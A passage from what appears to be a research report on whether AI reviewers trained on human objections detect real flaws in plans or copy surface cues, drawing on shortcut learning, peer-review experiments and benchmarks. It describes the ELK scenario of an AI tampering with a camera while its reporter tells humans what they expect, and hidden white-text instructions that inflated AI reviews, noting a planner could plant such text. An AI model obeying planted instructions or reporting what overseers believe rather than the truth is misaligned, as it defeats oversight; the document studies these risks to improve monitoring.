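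de Haan and colleagues report a real case from earlier work by Wang and colleagues in a driving simulator. An imitator that also saw the car's recent path predicted unseen human driving better than one that didn't. But when the two had to drive, it covered little more than half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. In their own tests, de Haan and colleagues added a marker of the previous action to video games and simple control tasks. Imitators that saw the marker either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same performance or never reached it. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes the same confusion in robots that learned from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours, even when they had large numbers of comparisons.

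Review records can also contain traces of the reviewer's objection. A stored plan may be labeled "changes requested", or include a note that the author moved a step after talking to the reviewer. If the trainer leaves these traces in, the imitator can predict most objections without reading the plan, but it won't have them when it sees a plan nobody has reviewed. A careful trainer can remove these traces, but rushed wording is harder to remove because it appears throughout the plan's text.

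The driving results are more useful for understanding the mechanism than for estimating the size of the effect. Mistakes can accumulate in driving because they change the model's next inputs, but a worker that judges one finished plan doesn't have that problem.

When two features predict the recorded answers equally well, a network may rely more on the one that is easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on artificial data with two useful features, varying how reliably each predicted the answer and how easily the network could extract it. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the easier one. When one feature was easier enough to extract, the networks over-relied on it even though it was right 85% of the time and the other was right 90% of the time. Deeper networks had a stronger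 bias toward the easier feature, while purely linear models had little.

Rushed wording shows in nearly every sentence of a plan, but finding steps in the wrong order requires comparing two of them. A small network trained only on review records would probably rely on the wording to predict objections. A large language model is trained on a great deal of other text before its first review, which could make the order of steps much easier to detect.

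### What reviewers leave out

Even an imitator that ignored every surface cue would learn only what reviewers chose to write down. A reviewer who sees that a plan deletes data too early and also takes the website offline on a weekday may mention only the deletion, because that mistake loses data. Another may not mention a missing backup step because the colleague who wrote the plan always makes a backup anyway. A perfect imitator would copy this selective comment, including the omissions.

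If reviewers notice a certain flaw in 90% of the plans that have it, and mention it in 70% of the cases where they notice it, they object to it in 63% of the plans that have it. An imitator that draws its responses in the same proportions also raises the flaw 63% of the time, even if it could recognise the flaw in the rest. If it instead always gives the likelier response, and can't tell which plans the reviewers would let pass, it raises this flaw every time. But by the same rule it never raises a flaw that reviewers mention in 40% of cases. Settings that seem purely technical can therefore stop an imitator from ever raising a flaw that reviewers sometimes mention.

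Not objecting can also become a mistake when the plans come from an AI system instead of a person. An engineer may have let a colleague's plan pass with the deletion listed before the check because she knew he would check the new copy first anyway. Software carrying out an AI system's plan would follow the listed order and delete at step 4, before the check. The two plans could be identical word for word, so an imitator that never learned who would carry them out can't tell that only the AI system's plan needs an objection.

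### Predicting the reviewer or reporting the truth

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, draws a related distinction using an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a convincing fake or tamper with the camera. The system may represent these changes internally to predict the picture correctly, while a person watching the video sees nothing wrong. So the developers train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

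Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could come out of this training. A "direct translator" translates what the model represents about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answers and have the same loss as long as people judge correctly, but their answers differ when the video fools the person.

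For plans, the counterparts are a truth-reporter, which objects when the model's own representation of the plan includes a flaw, and a human-predictor, which objects when a reviewer would have objected. A reviewer who reads only the step descriptions would approve the earlier plan with the faulty link into step 5. A human-predictor would approve it too, even if the model has traced the link and represents the error. If someone swaps the deletion and the check in an ordinary plan, a human-predictor's objection appears or disappears with the flaw, as the reviewer's would, which distinguishes it from a cue copier. Editing the wording therefore can't expose a human-predictor, so a test needs flaws that reviewers would miss.

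Ordinary imitation training favors the human-predictor. Christiano and colleagues note that simulating the human is in a sense the correct way to produce the labels, since a human produced them, and that training will favor the human-predictor if the human makes mistakes it can copy. The model can copy only mistakes that it can predict. If reviewers overlook 10 of 200 flawed plans at random, nothing in the plans predicts which ten, so the best the model can do is assign a 95% probability to an objection for each plan. If it then writes the likelier response, it objects to all 200 and does better than the reviewers did. But if the reviewers overlooked those ten because the flaw was in the links, the model can learn to overlook flaws in links too.

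In an appendix on such errors, Christiano and colleagues estimate how many training could tolerate. If 10,000 examples were enough to teach the direct translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would clearly be acceptable. Records of busy engineers reviewing each other's plans are very unlikely to be that accurate.

With perfect records, the outcome would depend on which reporter is easier to learn, and Christiano and colleagues give arguments in both directions. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to map the AI's concepts to human ones, so a preference for simple solutions should favour the translator. But that mapping gets more complicated as the AI's understanding of the world grows and diverges from ours, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the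 worst case and don't claim it is typical.

Experiments from the same period found that language models repeated human errors. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested several models on 817 questions, many of which people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Those models are long out of date and learned from general text rather than expert reviews, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a modern worker would repeat human errors.

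### The case for flaw detection

A model trained on honest human answers could learn to predict what a human would answer instead of learning to answer honestly. Many machine-learning researchers would expect it to learn honesty. The essay *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes a common hope that a smart enough model will do so, because honesty is natural to learn from honest examples. The essay is less confident, because predicting human answers is also natural to learn, especially for a model that already has to predict people.

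The hope that a worker will detect real flaws rests partly on what the model learned before it was trained on any reviews. Its earlier training may have included database manuals and accounts of failed migrations, so it may already represent the difference between deleting before a check and deleting after one. Training on objections would then only have to connect that representation to the right words. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) found that two things predict which features a language model uses after further training: how easily it can extract them beforehand, and how much evidence the new training data provides. Lovering and colleagues suggest that if a model can extract a deeper feature as easily as a surface one, it may need little or no explicit signal to prefer the deeper one. They say they haven't established a causal relationship.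 Their result fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that availability matters, but it is more hopeful, because earlier training can make real flaws more available.

The variety of expert objections is another, perhaps better, reason for optimism. In the 1,000-plan example, the model had to predict only whether the reviewer objected, but a real imitator has to predict what the objection says. Suppose the 200 flawed plans contain twenty different flaws, all equally common and equally likely to come with rushed wording. A cue copier has to divide its probability among twenty objections, which adds ln 20, or about 3.0, to the loss for each objection. Averaged over all 1,000 plans, that adds 0.6 per plan, compared with a loss of only 0.20 in the simpler example. A model that finds the actual flaw avoids this added loss.

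A cue copier could still reduce the extra loss by using more specific cues. If a plan's topic narrows the twenty objections to two, the extra loss falls from 3.0 to 0.7 per objection. A worker could learn to write about backups whenever a plan mentions deletion, and often be right. The argument is therefore strongest for records in which plans on the same topic drew different, precise objections, and weak for records full of vague remarks like "deleting customer data is risky".

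There is also direct evidence that models can represent an answer they don't give. This evidence comes from probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Probes could usually still read the correct answer from the models' middle layers. Accuracy was measured by how well the scores separated true answers from false ones, and the best method recovered 89% of the difference in accuracy between contexts where the models answered truthfully and contexts where they didn't. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75%. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe found the correct value in 73.9% of the cases where the model had just given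 a wrong one, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

These results support the claim that a capable model may already represent a flaw in a plan. But the models in both experiments still gave the wrong answer, just as a human-predictor would accept a flawed plan. Probes can also pick up cues. In one task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the right label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base. For one of the two models, predicting the label from the identifier scored 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the model's internal activity added almost nothing to the other available information. Internal activity added more on multiple-choice questions. None of these experiments involved plans, where a flaw can depend on how several steps fit together.

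Larger models with more pretraining can still rely on misleading features. *Think Twice* (2023) found that they generally did so less when answering questions, though with exceptions. *LEVI* (2024) draws on a theoretical result that a model can carry over misleading features from pretraining, and that clean new data may not remove them. If a model has already learned to associate typos with incompetence, even perfectly balanced review records might not undo that association.

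### Where the predictions differ

If AI workers trained on human objections mostly respond to surface cues, they should stop objecting to a flawed plan once its prose is tidied, and keep objecting to a rushed plan after its flaws are fixed. They should also catch a smaller share of flaws when a new planner writes in a new style, even if it makes only familiar mistakes. Using a more capable base model should make little difference unless the records of human objections used for training also change.

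If imitators mostly detect flaws, their objections should track the flaw in both edits. Their recall should stay about the same when the style is new and fall only when the kind of flaw is unfamiliar, with a smaller drop for more capable base models. A worker that predicts what human reviewers would say would also pass both edits, but it would accept plans with flaws that reviewers tended to miss or not mention. A probe might find signs of those flaws in plans the worker had just accepted.

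A single worker will probably detect some flaws and rely on cues for others. Given the arguments about varied objections and earlier training, detection is most likely for flaws that reviewers described often and precisely, such as the early deletion. Reliance on cues is more likely where the comments were vague or the flaw was hard to trace through the plan, as with the faulty links in AI-written plans.

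## Do automatic reviewers react to flaws or to wording?

The test suggested for the database migration reorders the steps in one version of the plan and only tidies the prose in the other. No study described here does this with plans, but researchers have done something similar with scientific papers. AI systems already write peer reviews, and a few are imitators because they learned from reviews by human experts. A researcher can damage a paper's reasoning, or change only its language, and see what happens to the review.

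The parts of a paper depend on each other, as the steps of a plan do, though a paper is far longer than a six-step plan and nobody carries it out. A paper's conclusion can claim more than its results support, much as a plan can put a deletion before the check that would make it safe. In both cases, every sentence may look fine until the reader compares two of them.

### Damaged reasoning and harmless edits

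Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, started with 133 papers accepted at major conferences on AI and language processing. They treat a paper's reasoning as a hierarchy in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support a finding. A paper is sound only if every link holds. Judging the method takes outside knowledge, but a reader can check the other links mostly from the paper itself.

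GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, mapped this hierarchy for each paper, broke one link and adjusted the text to fit. In one paper, it changed a claim that a system outperformed certain earlier methods into a claim that it outperformed all existing ones. In another, it followed a 5% improvement with "an even greater improvement of 7%" that no experiment had produced. In a third, it lowered a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, so that the score no longer supported the conclusion.

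These edits produced 391 damaged versions. Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 versions with harmless edits, such as British instead of American spelling, passive instead of active sentences, a few language mistakes, or tables moved to the end. An AI reviewer's output changes a little whenever its input does, so the harmless versions show how much it changes when there is nothing new to object to.

Dycke and Gurevych compared the review of each edited version with the review of the original by the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. A reviewer that detects broken reasoning should comment more on soundness, praise less and give a lower score, and these changes should be larger after an edit that breaks the reasoning than after a harmless one.

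None of the twelve systems Dycke and Gurevych tested did so to a statistically significant degree on any of the three measures. Most were general language models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, prompted to write a review. Two, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, had further training on human peer reviews. Two of the 36 comparisons passed the usual 5% threshold before correction for the number of tests, but chance alone would produce about that many.

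They also ranked the systems by a separation score, which they calculated for each measure and then averaged:

separation = |D − H| / σ

D is the average change in the reviews after damage, H is the average change after harmless edits, and σ is the standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits. Reviewer2 had the highest score of the twelve, at 0.126, and DeepReviewer scored 0.042. Dycke and Gurevych also simulated a good reviewer to check that the measures could detect one. The simulated reviewer paraphrased an existing review. For the damaged versions only, it also added a comment on the planted flaw and lowered the overall score. This reviewer scored 1.702, and its reaction was significant on all three measures.

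Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer are the systems most similar to the worker in this experiment, so their low scores are evidence against the idea that training on expert reviews is enough to teach flaw detection. DeepReviewer was trained from Phi-4, which allows a rough comparison. Without training on reviews, Phi-4 scored 0.072 with a generic prompt and 0.029 with the conference's reviewing guidelines in the prompt. DeepReviewer's score falls between the two. But both trained reviewers started from small models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about what the same training would do for a far more capable model.

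The harmless edits also changed the reviews substantially. On average, only 27% to 57% of the distinct statements in a pair of reviews appeared in both, depending on the system. Some of this difference is random, because the two trained reviewers don't produce the same text each time. But the prompted models ran with settings that minimize such variation, and even they reached only 57% at best. Yet the harmless edits barely changed the average number of soundness comments or the average score. So these systems don't seem to mark papers down for surface cues such as typos. Their comments seem to vary with incidental details of the text, but not in any consistent direction.

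### How much the null result rules out

Three researchers in language processing checked 92 of the damaged versions. They judged that 90.2% of the edits made the paper less sound and that 91.3% were plausible. But they agreed only slightly on whether an edit made the paper less sound, with a score of 0.20 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some edits did little more than insert the word "significant". When experts disagree about whether a paper has a flaw, an AI reviewer that doesn't mention it hasn't clearly made a mistake.

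Averages can also hide individual detections. A system that reacted exactly as the simulated reviewer did, but to only one damaged paper in twenty, would have a separation score of about 0.085, well within the range of the real systems. Real reviews also vary more than the simulated ones, so a system that caught somewhat more than one flaw in twenty could still score that low. The experiment therefore shows that these systems don't detect flaws reliably, but they may still detect some.

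Dycke and Gurevych argue that a reviewer that doesn't react under these controlled conditions will fail on real papers too. That seems too strong, since natural flaws can be cruder than a missing condition on a claim. Dycke and Gurevych also shortened papers that were too long for a model and left out all appendices, so some systems may never have received both halves of a contradiction.

### Contradictions that a reviewer names

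*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) also planted flaws, but counted a success whenever the review identified the flaw, which is close to what this report calls recall. For each of 257 conference papers, a language model drew a graph of the claims, evidence and methods. Another model rewrote one passage at a time to contradict the rest of the paper, producing 1,164 versions with one contradiction each.

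The graph measures a contradiction's severity by the number of links between it and the nearest main claim, so a contradiction at distance 0 alters a main claim itself. A main claim of one paper was that an image-recognition model can defend itself against manipulated pictures without outside help. The distance-0 edit reversed this claim. The distance-3 edit changed some numerical settings of the defence.

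Teo and colleagues' system reads the paper in three passes, first for an outline, then for detail and weaknesses, and finally to write the review. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4, while the three older systems they compared it with run on OpenAI models. The table shows the percentage of contradictions each system identified.

| System | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
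| Three-pass system, four reviews | 73.4 | 47.2 | 31.7 | 27.4 | 41.0 |
| Three-pass system, one review | 60.8 | 32.4 | 19.6 | 14.5 | 28.3 |
| LLM-Review with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.4 | 22.8 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 16.4 |
| LLM-Review | 14.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| AI Reviewer | 11.2 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| AgentReview | 14.8 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The third and fourth rows are meant to separate the effect of the model from that of the design. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 to LLM-Review, the simplest of the older systems, raised its rate from 6.4% to 16.4%. The three-pass design on the same model raised it further, to 28.3%. Teo and colleagues conclude that both the model and the design matter. But when they changed LLM-Review's model, they also let it read whole papers, which the original version cuts off early. Some of the gain they credit to Claude may therefore come from the extra text, since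 a system can't notice a contradiction on a page it never receives.

The highest rates come from counting a contradiction as found if any of four reviews mentions it. For a worker, that would mean sending the planner four sets of objections, most of them about something else. Teo and colleagues don't report how often their system raises a problem that isn't there. In a separate trial, researchers submitted their own manuscripts and agreed with 56 of the 82 weaknesses they rated. Authors aren't neutral judges of their own work, but quite a few of the objections were probably wrong or at least unpersuasive.

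An AI judge decided whether each review had caught the contradiction. It recognised 86.8% of the three-pass system's correct detections, so the true detection rates may be a little higher. But the planted text may have made the task too easy. People who read 50 of the contradictions found that 34% didn't flow naturally from the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A system could notice this break in the flow, which the test itself introduced, and then look for a reason to object.

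Teo and colleagues also tested the systems on natural flaws, using 211 papers whose authors had withdrawn them because of an error. The three-pass system named exactly the error in the withdrawal notice for 16.1% of the papers, and raised a similar concern for 26.1%. Teo and colleagues write that every system did worse on these papers than on the planted contradictions, but by their own totals the AI Reviewer did better, with 9.0% exact matches on the withdrawn papers compared with 6.5% on the planted contradictions. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, and some of the notices were vague, so the two sets of rates aren't really comparable. The only safe conclusion seems to be that even the best of these systems missed most of the real errors.

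Teo and colleagues also measured what the reviews criticized, such as the experiments or the clarity of the writing. Of the four systems, AgentReview came closest to human reviewers in both its mix of criticisms and its text, but it found only 6.0% of the contradictions. The three-pass system found several times as many, though it focused more on validity and less on clarity and novelty than human reviewers did. None of these systems was trained on human reviews for this purpose, so this isn't a test of imitation learning. Still, a developer who chose the system most similar to human reviewers would have picked one of the worst at finding contradictions.

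### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

For the systems that run on OpenAI models, the findings may not disagree. These systems named about 6% of the contradictions, and by the rough arithmetic above, a reviewer that reacted fully to 6% of flaws would get a separation score of about 0.1 at most. With a score that low, Dycke and Gurevych would have found no significant effect.

The success of the three-pass system and, to a lesser extent, of LLM-Review with Claude needs explaining. Dycke and Gurevych tested no Claude model. The age of the models can't fully explain the difference, because their strongest prompted models date from the first half of 2025, as does Claude Sonnet 4. But they also relied heavily on small models, which were weaker.

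The flaws also differ in how easy they are to notice. A statement that a defence fails is hard to overlook in a paper with ten pages of evidence that the defence works well. A claim to outperform all existing models is a common exaggeration, and a reader sees that it contradicts the paper only by checking which models the experiments included. The flaws in Dycke and Gurevych's study are probably more like the contradictions at distance 2 or 3 in Teo and colleagues' study, of which a single three-pass review found 15% to 20%.

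The results also depend on how the reviews are scored. A review that usually lists five weaknesses may replace one complaint about the experiments with a complaint about the contradiction. Teo and colleagues would count that as a success, but Dycke and Gurevych's measures might not change, because the number of soundness comments, the share of praise and the score could all stay the same. A worker needs to name the flaw, but the average change in Dycke and Gurevych's measures is a useful check on a reviewer that raises so many points that one is bound to be right.

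Nobody has yet run the three-pass system on Dycke and Gurevych's papers and scored it by mention. Doing so would help determine how much each of these differences contributes.

### Confident and hesitant wording

Typos and British spelling are weak cues. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger one, how confidently a paper is written. They took 504 papers from the 2026 round of ICLR, a large AI conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a hesitant version of each paper, under instructions to keep the evidence and the scope of every claim the same. In their example, a problem "poses a clear methodological challenge" in one version and "appears challenging" in the other. Six models reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10. Macharla Vasu and colleagues counted a score above 4.5 as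 an acceptance.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hesitant version scored higher | Average scores (confident / hesitant) | Only confident version accepted | Only hesitant version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 / 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 / 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 / 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
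| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 / 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 / 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 / 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models significantly favoured the confident version. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL almost never changed a verdict, but only because they accepted nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the higher score to the confident version about seven times as often as to the hesitant one. Its average scores differ by only 0.4 points, less than they typically vary when it reviews the same paper repeatedly. But random variation would change verdicts about equally often in both directions, and the changes in the table clearly favour the confident version.

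The same team also rewrote the papers to read as if a native or a non-native speaker of English had written them, without adding any mistakes. No model significantly preferred either version. GPT-5.5 could tell the versions apart, because when the researchers told it to give weight to style in a subset of 126 papers, it preferred the native-like version 6.8 times as often as the other. So the models don't respond to every change of style.

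It's less clear that hesitant wording is only a surface cue. A plan that says step 3 "should copy all records" may come from an engineer who has doubts about the copying tool, and a reviewer would be right to ask about them. The hesitant papers contained 13.6 hedging words per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. An automatic check of factual consistency also rated the hesitant papers lower than the other rewrites, at 0.895 out of 1, though the rating rose to 0.935 once the researchers removed the hedging and emphatic words. Perhaps the models partly reacted to claims that read as weaker.

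Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for hedging. All six models scored the hesitant versions lower than the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. In a further test with three of the models, adding hedges to confident papers lowered the scores every time, while removing emphatic words made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

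In a worker, this could count against careful planners. A colleague who writes "I think the copy will be complete, but I haven't tested it" gives the reviewer useful information, but might draw an objection that an AI planner could avoid by stating the same step flatly. Macharla Vasu and colleagues planted no flaws, however, so their results don't show whether confident wording would make a reviewer miss a flaw it would otherwise have named.

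Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores also agreed best with those of human reviewers, at 0.882 on the researchers' measure of agreement, compared with 0.835 between human reviewers. Yet it had the strongest preference for confident wording, so its agreement with experts on ordinary papers did not reveal the bias. Similarly, the imitator that relied on rushed wording agreed with reviewers on 94% of the hypothetical plans.

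Text can also influence AI reviewers more directly, by giving them instructions. Teo and colleagues hid instructions in tiny white letters in 50 rejected papers, asking any AI reviewer for an enthusiastic review. LLM-Review then wrote more positive reviews, and the average score that another model inferred from them rose from 6.9 to 9.3 out of 10. The three-pass system detected the hidden text in only 8 of the 50 papers. A planner could put similar instructions in a plan, with or without being told to, and a worker that obeyed them would pass the plan without judging it.

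### Questions that make no sense

So far, the AI has been explicitly asked to review something. A worker is usually asked to do something, and has to notice by itself when the request is a bad idea. Two benchmarks come closer to this situation, though neither uses plans.

BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, is a set of questions that use real technical terms but have no sensible answer. An invented example for the migration is "How far should we raise the schema tension before copying the customer records?" The second version has 100 such questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three AI judges decide whether each response clearly rejects the question, challenges it in part, or answers as if it made sense.

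According to Arena, a website that compares AI models, models clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of questions across 88 combinations of model and settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate at 91%, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro at 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 37%. In May 2026, the benchmark's repository, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, added the chat version of GPT-5.5, with 34 clear rejections and 39 partial challenges. Letting models reason for longer made several model families reject fewer questions. Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, which would be a problem in an AI worker.

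The ranking partly reflects how a model responds to a problem it has noticed, since a model that points out the problem and then tries to help anyway gets less credit than one that declines. Gostev defends this in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), arguing that a disclaimer isn't the same as rejecting the premise. But Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, a critique on a personal website, reports that in about 6% of the responses scored as accepting nonsense, the model had in fact said that the premise was made up. That is too few to explain a range from 2% to 91%. For a worker, Gostev's stricter standard seems right in any case, because a worker that mentions a concern about the deletion and then carries it out still destroys the records.

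Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, planted errors in mathematics problems and tested 15 models with and without an instruction to check the premises for errors. Without the instruction, GPT-4o pointed out the error in 11.0% of the flawed problems, and DeepSeek-V3, the best of the group, in 40.5%. With it, their rates rose to 57.4% and 68.8%. The most extreme case was o4-mini, which went from 4.0% to 74.2%. Evidently many of these models could find the error but didn't look for it or didn't mention it. Li and colleagues observed that some reasoning models noticed an inconsistency while working on the problem but left it out of the answer.

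This is encouraging for training on objections, which acts like an instruction to check every time. A model that can already find flaws may only need to learn to look for them. But Li and colleagues gave the instruction only with flawed problems, so a model that objected to everything once asked to check would have scored 100%. Every question in BullshitBench is nonsense, so neither benchmark can distinguish a discerning worker from one that objects far too often.

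Anyone who knows the vocabulary can also see that a question about the tension of a database schema is absurd. The early deletion, however, is a flaw only because of the order of two sensible steps, so a model could reject every question in BullshitBench and still miss it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has both the highest score there and the strongest preference for confident wording in the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, so a model that resists nonsense can still be swayed by tone.

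### Which flaws draw an objection?

The systems in these experiments react most reliably when a text openly contradicts its own main point. So a strong model with a careful reading procedure would probably object to a plan that promises to keep all customer records and then deletes them without a copy. Li and colleagues likewise found that models detected direct contradictions more easily than errors in a chain of reasoning. When a flaw is several links away from the main claim, recall falls to around 15% for one careful review and to 3% or 4% for the older systems. The faulty link that feeds the old copy into step 5 is this kind of flaw.

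The early deletion is somewhere in between. Finding it requires comparing two steps, but the steps are adjacent in a half-page plan, while the reviewers of papers had to connect passages many pages apart. Shorter texts should make the worker's task easier, so the low rates for papers may well underestimate the rates for plans of this size. This advantage would disappear for a large project, where an AI planner's output could be as long as a paper.

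In one of Li and colleagues' error types, the model receives a valid problem with a partial solution that contains a mistake, and has to continue from there. This is closer to the worker's position than anything in peer review, since a worker may receive step 4 after someone else has planned steps 1 to 3. Li and colleagues report that these procedural errors are among the harder ones to catch. A worker may find it even harder to be sure that an earlier step is wrong, because most plans lack the definite answers that mathematics problems have.

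The automatic reviewers that Dycke and Gurevych tested, including the two trained on human reviews, did not measurably react to exaggerated claims or missing qualifications. In a plan, a similar flaw might be a step that assumes the copying tool works for all tables when somebody has tried it on only one. More recent models may do better, but none of these experiments tests them on such flaws.

None of the experiments removed a necessary step, either. The planted flaws change what a text claims, so a reader can find them by comparing passages. A worker can't find a missing backup that way. The worker has to know that a migration needs one and notice that it's absent, which takes knowledge of migrations more than close reading. Dycke and Gurevych suspect that AI reviewers are better at recalling knowledge than at checking a paper's logic, so omissions might be easier for a worker to find than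 these results suggest. This should be tested separately, because omitted constraints seem to make up a growing share of the flaws as AI planners improve.

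## Does flaw detection survive a change of author?

The peer-review experiments changed a text and checked whether the review changed in response. A worker trained on colleagues' plans faces a change of author instead. Researchers have trained checkers on one group of authors' work and tested them on another's, using summaries, exam questions, mathematical solutions and peer reviews. None of these studies used plans, and only some trained the checkers on human judgments. A new author can change the mistakes, the prose and the difficulty of the problems at once, so a fall in accuracy can have more than one cause.

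### Human critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment closest to the worker's case in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They asked people to criticise short summaries, each covering one aspect of a passage. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the person criticising it said it should mention that the setting was a video game. The researchers then trained language models to imitate such critiques by predicting their words from the passage, the topic and the summary.

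The training critiques were about summaries written by AI models. The test summaries came from three sources: the best of the researchers' models, people doing the task honestly, and the same people trying to hide a flaw. For two of the three sources, the author changed from an AI to a human, while the worker faces a change from human to AI.

For each question, six people looked for flaws, two for each of the three sources, one with help and one without. Those with help saw up to eight critiques by the model. They found about 50% more flaws than those without, with increases for all three sources. The people who had hidden a flaw also wrote down what it was. Readers with help found that flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without help, each give or take 5 points. Critiques written with help were about as likely to be judged valid. The people who had written the misleading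 summaries judged 71% of them valid, compared with 73% of those written without help.

These figures measure people working with an assistant, so they don't give the imitator's own recall. If the help never caused anyone to miss a flaw, it helped readers find about a quarter of the hidden flaws they would otherwise have missed (18 out of 73). There is also no false-objection rate, because the researchers made the model critique every summary, even a perfect one.

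The result shows that an imitator can name some flaws in the work of authors it didn't train on. We can only guess whether that carries over to plans. A reader can check a summary against the passage, but a worker checking a plan to move a database may not be able to inspect the servers and tools it refers to. The models are also four years old, and a modern worker would probably do better.

### When the new author is better

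AI planners keep improving, so a worker will often see plans by a better author than most of those in its records. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges in that position. Each judge reads a question and two answers by the same model, one right and one wrong, and has to pick the right one.

Singh and colleagues divided the answering models by how often a single attempt solved a problem. On DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, the weak models succeeded 17% to 26% of the time and the strong ones 42% to 50%, with no model in between. The strong models were mostly newer too. The researchers trained three base models as judges, using three training methods for each, and calculated

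FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

J_weak is a judge trained on the weak models' answers, and the label on Acc shows whose answers it is judging. A negative value means the judge does worse on the strong models' answers. On DeepScaleR, the value was negative for all nine combinations of base model and method.

Part of that drop may come from judges facing harder questions rather than from the change of author. A pair needs one right and one wrong answer from the same model, and the researchers drew 20 answers per question. If a weak model failed all 20 times, they discarded the question for that model, which removed many hard questions. Strong models lost many easy questions because they always got them right. The strong models' answers therefore came with harder questions.

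A second measure keeps the test answers the same and changes only the judge's training:

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

Retraining on strong models' answers helped in every case. The largest gain was 7.6 percentage points, for the biggest judge, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of good and bad judgments. Imitating good judgments, the method most similar to the worker's training, gained very little, even though the smaller judges generally had their largest drops on strong answers when trained this way. If unfamiliar authors had caused most of that drop, retraining on those authors should have repaired more of it. The harder questions may have been the main cause, or imitation may have taught these judges little from either training set.

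Judges trained on strong models' answers also lost accuracy when they moved to weak models' answers, with one exception among the nine, but they lost less. They were about as accurate there as judges trained on weak answers from the start. If the same holds for plans, records of beginners' plans would prepare a worker badly for a strong AI planner, while records of expert plans would still be useful for judging a beginner's plan.

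The step from these judges to human objections is large. Another AI model wrote the training judgments, and the researchers used the known right answers to separate the good ones from the bad. Review records have no such filter for reviewers' mistakes. A judge that compares two answers also has an easier task than the worker, because exactly one answer is guaranteed to be wrong, while the worker has no sound version of the plan for comparison.

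Most judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training, even when the same models wrote the answers. A worker could similarly get worse at finding flaws when familiar colleagues switch from planning database migrations to planning payroll work.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, controlled better for question difficulty. They had 15 models each solve problems and check every model's solutions, using 4,444 problems from mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. They compared authors' wrong answers only on problems that every author had got wrong at least once, so a stronger author could not look harder to check simply because it had failed on different problems.

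The drop remained, and it could be very large. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The same trend appeared in all three subjects and for nearly all the checkers. Checkers accepted most correct solutions whoever wrote them, and slightly more from stronger authors. An AI worker with this pattern would show a falling false-objection rate as authors got stronger, which a team could mistake for improvement in the worker.

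Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of mistake stronger authors make. Weak authors often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice. A strong author may overlook a case early on but reason consistently from there, leaving no contradiction to notice. Another model searched the solutions for surface-level errors and found fewer in those by stronger authors.

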